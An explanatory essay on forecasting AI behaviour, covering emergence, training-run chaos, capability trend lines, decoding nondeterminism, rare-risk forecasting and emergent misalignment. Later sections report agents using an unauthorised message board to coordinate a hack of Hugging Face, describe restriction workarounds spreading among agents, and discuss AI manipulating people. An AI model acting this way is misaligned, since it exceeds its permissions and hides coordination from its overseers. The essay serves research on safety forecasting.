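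Zhao and colleagues also tested whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two groups. They replaced the score with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and the models still fell into two groups. The argument by Schaeffer and colleagues therefore cannot explain this case. No model with one layer could add the longer numbers, so there was also a real minimum size. Successful models first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which success became usual.

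Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from a finished model with 500 million parameters. They reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on different mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored close to zero. At 10%, some still did, but others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or more, and a model three times larger did so when questions made up 10% of the data.

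A score near zero on multiple-choice questions means the model failed to give a valid answer. The two groups in this experiment therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned the format, not in how much they knew. Results from retraining two layers may also not apply to models trained from scratch. Even so, the distribution of training losses across the 80 models had a single smooth peak, so one number would predict them well, but nobody could have predicted from the loss which models could answer the questions.

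Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used ten models of each size, each trained with a different random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. In each model that learned the task, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for most of early training and then rose abruptly.

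The rise happened when parts of the network called attention heads learned which earlier tokens to use. To test whether this caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the rise and inserted them into a copy of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the ability, so the rest of the network evidently needed little more than the right patterns to do the task. Each of their main tests used a single prompt, although they report that the results also hold with several.

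An artificial task shows why such learning can be abrupt. Each output bit depends on three of 16 input bits and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. A network that has found only two of the three still can't predict the output better than chance, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network found the right bits for another output. The order varied with the random seed. When Baherwani and colleagues directed the network's attention to the right bits, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

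If abilities depend on the seed in this way, a forecast for one large model should be a probability. Small models can show whether that probability is rising, but developers need many runs of each size to measure it. With ten runs, they cannot easily distinguish a 60% chance of success from an 80% chance.

### Training runs that diverge

Two training runs can end up far apart even if they start almost identically. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image-recognition networks on the same data in the same order, removed all other sources of randomness, and made a small change to one network in each pair. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the two networks learn different solutions.

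The finished networks were compared by measuring the loss along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. The loss rose and then fell, which means the two networks were in separate valleys and averaging their weights would give a worse network. Different weights can represent the same function, because swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. But rearranging the neurons to match did not remove the rise in the loss, so the networks had probably learned different functions, even though they reached similar accuracy.

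The same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the starting weights to lead to separate valleys. In the doubling map, by contrast, an error grows at the same rate whenever it occurs. The distance between two training runs also did not grow exponentially, so a Lyapunov exponent would summarize it poorly.

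These experiments used small networks, and Kwok and colleagues tested language models only during further training on a specific task. In some of those tests, a language model that had trained for longer was more sensitive to small changes. The experiments also measured accuracy on a single task, where the two networks did equally well. They show how runs with the same recipe can diverge, but not how often this leads to different abilities.

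### Trend lines for the whole field

A forecaster can also ignore the details of individual models and fit a line to each year's best results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, does this with the 50% time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take on each of a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of successive models lie close to a straight line, so the short model consists of a starting value and a doubling time.

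METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about 207 days. Time Horizon 1.1, a new version with more tasks (METR, 2026), gives 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The last column of the table applies each rate to a model with a horizon of four hours.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Four-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 207 days | 3.4 times | 46 hours |
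| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 190 hours |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,180 hours |

The forecasts range from just over one week to about seven months of work, at 40 hours per week. Most of the difference comes from the choice of starting date, because the new collection of tasks gives a doubling time of 196 days when METR includes all models since 2019. All three lines describe part of the past well. A forecaster who believes that progress sped up in 2024 will use the shortest doubling time, but that estimate rests on the fewest models, and the fitted line does not show how long the faster growth will last.

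To judge that, the forecaster needs an explanation of the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It attributes much of the increase to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Developers could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large part, its share cannot keep growing, so the post predicts slower progress from 2026 or 2027. This is a plausible reason for the trend to slow, but it does not reliably show when that will happen.

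The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the results, so a model can have a score even if it took only some of the tests. In data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so continuing at that rate would give 166 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167.

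The index has been steadier than the estimates of METR's doubling time, but the two measure growth differently. The size of a point on the index is arbitrary, so a gain of 15 points a year does not mean that the amount of work models can do grows by a fixed amount each year. If each further 15 points corresponded to tasks ten times as long, a straight line on the index would mean exponential growth in the time horizon. Epoch also found that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast based on the older trend would have been wrong here too.

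### When the tests become too easy

METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if it has tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. If a model completes nearly all of them, METR can tell that its horizon is longer than eight hours but learns little about how much longer. Adding a few longer tasks does not solve the problem, because a model that succeeds on three out of five could have a true success rate on such tasks of anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

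By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A chart that treated such lower limits as exact values would show progress slowing, even if the true horizon were still doubling every 89 days.

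Adding harder tasks takes time and money, since someone has to do each task to measure how long it takes a person. A task that takes one person a month requires at least a month of skilled work before METR can use it to test a model. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon would grow by about a quarter during that month. The new tasks can also change the estimated trend, because they may differ from the old ones in ways other than length.

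The Epoch index can stay useful longer than any single test because Epoch can add harder tests and connect them to the old scale through models tested on both the old and the new. This works only if those models get some answers right and some wrong on each test, since a score of 0% or 100% sets only a limit on a model's capability. The method also assumes one number describes a model well enough across all the tests. If new models improve much faster at programming than at other work, their scores will depend on how many programming tests Epoch includes.

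## Language models in use: single outputs, rare behaviour and groups of agents

Two runs of the same language model on the same prompt often give different answers, so running a copy first may not show what the model will answer. This happens even though the model's parameters stop changing once training ends, anyone with a copy knows exactly the law the model follows, and the prompt supplies the starting state.

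### One prompt, eighty answers

Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a score z for each possible next token, and the software that runs it draws a token at random with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If the top-scoring token scores one point more than the next, it is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so chance should play no part.

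For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

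The differences come from rounding. A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. If it keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and it splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size. The answer to a prompt therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. The same batch would always produce the same answers, but users cannot see the load, so the variation looks random to them. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the programs so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to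 42.

An earlier paper, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), also traced the problem to rounding, but attributed the changing order of addition to parallel parts of a chip finishing at different times. Thinking Machines Lab replies that a language model's calculations hardly ever add numbers in the order they arrive. The 1,000 identical answers are strong evidence for the lab's explanation, at least on a single server. Answers can also change with other factors, such as the type of chip and the number format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that a small model with 1.1 billion parameters repeated its answers perfectly within one 16-bit format, but that its answers in two different 16-bit formats agreed only 41% of the time.

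### How two answers separate

A rounding error changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied for first place. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The model calculates every later token from text that includes the chosen word, so the rest of the answer can change as well. These near-ties seem to occur sooner on harder questions. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared software packages for running language models and found that the answers diverged much earlier on difficult tests.

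Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the numerical input to a model in extremely small steps. Most steps had no effect on its final internal state, because rounding erased them, but a few made the state jump. They also adjusted an input until two next tokens were nearly tied. Moving that input by one ten-billionth changed which token ranked first about 16% of the time.

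If errors grew steadily from one token to the next, a Lyapunov exponent would show how long two answers stay similar. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for such growth in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They added a tiny random change to the numbers that represent the prompt, then compared the resulting texts at temperature zero. In about 90% of the pairs, both runs at first chose the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. The distance jumped when the runs first chose different tokens.

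Jaca and colleagues see this as a sign of chaos but acknowledge that the jumps prevent a robust estimate of the exponent. The horizon formula is therefore of little use here. In the doubling map, the size of an error shows how many steps remain before the forecast fails, whereas two copies of a language model can produce identical text for hundreds of tokens and then diverge without warning at the next near tie.

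An error can also disappear, which never happens in the doubling map. Jaca and colleagues limited the model's input to a window of recent tokens. With a window of intermediate size, the runs never separated, because identical new tokens filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt.

Researchers can remove the jumps by feeding the model a blend of possible tokens at each step instead of a single one. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) measured a Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step in a small model run this way. In the same run, the most probable token kept repeating the same cycle of seven tokens. Small errors in the internal state nearly doubled with each cycle, but the most probable tokens could have been predicted perfectly. The exponent does not apply to ordinary text generation, which does not blend tokens.

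Some features of ordinary text do have a short model. At low temperatures, small language models often get stuck repeating a phrase. If the next token in the loop leads its best competitor by g points, the chance of leaving the loop at any step is roughly e^(−g/T). Over N tokens, the expected number of exits reaches one when

T = g/ln N.

With a lead of six points, this gives a temperature of 0.87 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.43 for a text of a million. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) found that two families of small models followed this exponential rule, except that the lead grew as the loop repeated and then levelled off. The rule gives the odds of escape within a certain length, but not what the model will write afterwards.

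### Averages over many questions

Average accuracy on a long test is much more stable than a single answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in a 16-bit format, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 1.04 percentage points on MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, and 9.15 points, or nearly three problems, on AIME'24, which has only 30.

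The number of questions explains part of the difference. If the result on each question varied independently and by the same amount, the longer test would have about a quarter of the spread of the shorter one. Its spread was actually about a ninth as large, probably because the model solved many of the easier MATH500 problems in every set-up.

A difference of two points between models on a 30-question test therefore means very little, even if each model answered at temperature zero. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several random runs and reporting error bars, or calculating in a 32-bit format. In that format, the spread for the same model fell to zero on AIME'24 and to 0.12 points on MATH500.

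### Forecasting rare behaviour

Average behaviour is a poor guide to very rare events. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of containing dangerous instructions, a test with 1,000 prompts would find none 99.9% of the time, so it would rarely distinguish this model from one that never gives such instructions. Yet among ten million answers, about ten would contain them.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extract more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour. When the behaviour is producing a particular sentence, they can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's tokens, even if p is far too small for the sentence to appear in a test. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test to the riskiest in a much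 larger set.

The method first converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that for a broad class of distributions the share of prompts above a high score follows a simple rule:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives a score of −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back to a probability gives

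−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) n^(1/a).

The left side is the length, in nats, of the best code for an event of probability Q(n). Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks this code length by the same factor. The table applies the formula to a made-up case, with the first two rows taken from the test.

| One prompt in | has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
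| 100 (measured) | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.065 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it is based on. If the second measurement had been 0.00004 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would have been 0.004, about a quarter of the original forecast.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 prompts per substance written by another language model. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 prompts, 72% were. The average error in these settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so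 the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, underestimating the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

Most of those probabilities were tiny because each was for one exact sentence. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

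The method assumes that test prompts come from the same source as prompts in real use. Attackers break this assumption when they adapt to a model's refusals, and so do ordinary users when they find new uses for the model. Even without such changes, a test can miss a rare type of prompt. If one prompt in 50,000 comes from a group of users unlike all the others, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one, so the ten highest scores will almost certainly include none from that group. The longest extrapolations in the experiments covered a factor of about 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but extrapolating from a thousand prompts to a billion covers a factor of a million, and nobody could check the result in advance.

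### Emergent misalignment

A forecaster using this method has to know which behaviour to look for. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a behaviour that few people would have thought to test for. They fine-tuned language models, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. When the examples taught a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike "emergent abilities", which appear as models get larger, it appears after a little extra training.

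*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%.

Researchers later found that a very short description captures much of the change. The residual stream that runs through a large transformer's layers can shift in thousands of independent directions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), earlier experiments showed that models fine-tuned on different narrow data sets had shifted in nearly the same direction. Removing this direction at every layer reduced one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at a single layer reduced them to 4%.

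Nobody could have used this description to predict the original discovery, because the researchers needed a misaligned model to find the direction. They subtracted the original model's activity from the misaligned model's. Researchers also needed hindsight to find the GraphCast starting states whose forecasts tracked the weather for a month.

The direction also explains less than the 0.25% figure suggests. The researchers who found it warned that the full representation might still have many dimensions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small set of directions from a model's activity eliminated the misalignment, but removing them from the weight updates did not. These directions therefore describe how the misalignment appears in a finished model better than how training produces it. In the experiment with financial data, pushing the model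 towards honesty along another direction lowered the misalignment rate only from 41% to between 21% and 24%.

A short model found after one event can still help with the next. If different data sets keep producing the same shift, a developer can check each newly fine-tuned model for that shift before release. The check would catch only the kind of misalignment researchers already know about.

Information from before the fine-tuning would be more useful to a forecaster. A misaligned model may answer some questions badly and others normally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. This suggests that the pattern of damage was partly foreseeable, but someone still had to think of those questions.

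### Groups of agents

Language models increasingly work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks and can exchange messages. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Testing agents one at a time can miss behaviour that depends on communication between them.

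Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way around some restriction. If they work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and on average only one does. If they share a message board, the first to succeed can tell the other 999. A 0.1% success rate measured on single agents is therefore compatible with one agent getting around the restriction or with all 1,000 doing so. Jones and colleagues' formula for the total risk of many queries multiplies separate probabilities, so it would also need a model of how methods spread between agents.

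### Whether irreducibility makes AI unpredictable

Some people argue from general theorems that nobody can predict what advanced AI systems will do. One version applies undecidability to language models, because a model that can write and run programs can start any computation.

However, Turing's proof only rules out a method that works for all programs, so we may still be able to prove facts about a particular one. For example, if a filter deletes a certain word from everything a model writes, we can prove that the word will never reach the user, however complicated the model is. If a model always stops after 1,000 tokens, its answer to a given prompt is decidable, because we can run the model and see. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Checking them all would take too much computation, but the model's answer to each one is still decidable.

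Computational irreducibility is more relevant because it concerns how much computation a prediction takes. Nobody has proved that language models are irreducible, but there may well be no way to find the 1,000th token of an answer with much less work than generating the first 999. Even so, generating 1,000 tokens takes little compute, so developers can run a model millions of times before they release it. But they cannot test it in advance on everything it will respond to, such as the prompts people will write next year, the websites an agent will visit and the messages it will receive from other agents. The main difficulty is therefore that these inputs are unknown, and a faster way to calculate the model's outputs would not remove it.

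Irreducibility also applies to exact outcomes. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that a cellular automaton can have a predictable coarse description even if its details have no shortcut. Language models also have predictable coarse properties, such as the average score on a long test or the time it takes to escape from a loop. The general theorems do not rule out such forecasts, but the properties that matter for safety may not be among those that can be forecast. For example, a filter can easily guarantee that a word is absent, but people want to know whether the text could help someone build a weapon, and a model can give the same help in other words.

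People can sometimes predict the outcome of a more capable system's behaviour without predicting each of its actions. Anyone who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play as well as the program does, so a weaker player cannot predict all its moves. But the weaker player can predict a coarse property of the game very reliably, namely that the program will win. That forecast depends on knowing that the program is trying to win. Emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of training can change what a language model tends to do, so a forecaster cannot always assume they know what a model is trying to do.

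### Chaos as a limit on AI systems' own predictions

Chaos limits the predictions of AI systems as it limits those of people. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research project AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a system with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. It could do all the calculations Laplace imagined, but it could not measure the state of the world exactly.

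In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. Twelve hits multiply the uncertainty by 5^12, or about 240 million, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, so no amount of intelligence could predict the ball's path much beyond twelve hits.

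Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems usually remain predictable, but describe two exceptions. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into one of several kinds of behaviour depending on how it starts. For example, if a pinball table had two chambers that the ball could enter but not leave, the long-run statistics might be easy to calculate for each chamber, but no one could predict before the game which set would apply.

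They also discuss how single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Whether this makes a person's behaviour unpredictable is an open question. If it does, people would be harder for an AI system to manipulate, because it could not foresee their responses. Copying a brain on a computer would also be harder, because a simulation needs a short model of each neuron, and a chaotic neuron may not have a short model that is good enough, especially if it is non-stationary or multistable.

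Critics object to drawing conclusions about power from limits on prediction. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* pointed out that Heninger had analysed a table without a player, which does not show how well anyone could play. Another reply, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligence but argues that it could still outsmart humanity.

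The objection is sound, because a player with fast enough reactions does not need to predict twelve bounces. They can watch the ball and correct its path whenever it reaches a flipper. If they know its position to within a millimetre before a bounce, they know it to within about five millimetres afterwards, and can then look again. Heninger himself notes that good players try to keep the ball in the more predictable parts of the table. Similarly, an AI system trying to manipulate someone might be unable to predict a conversation ten replies ahead, but it can read each reply before writing the next message. Chaos is a greater obstacle to plans that cannot be corrected along the way.
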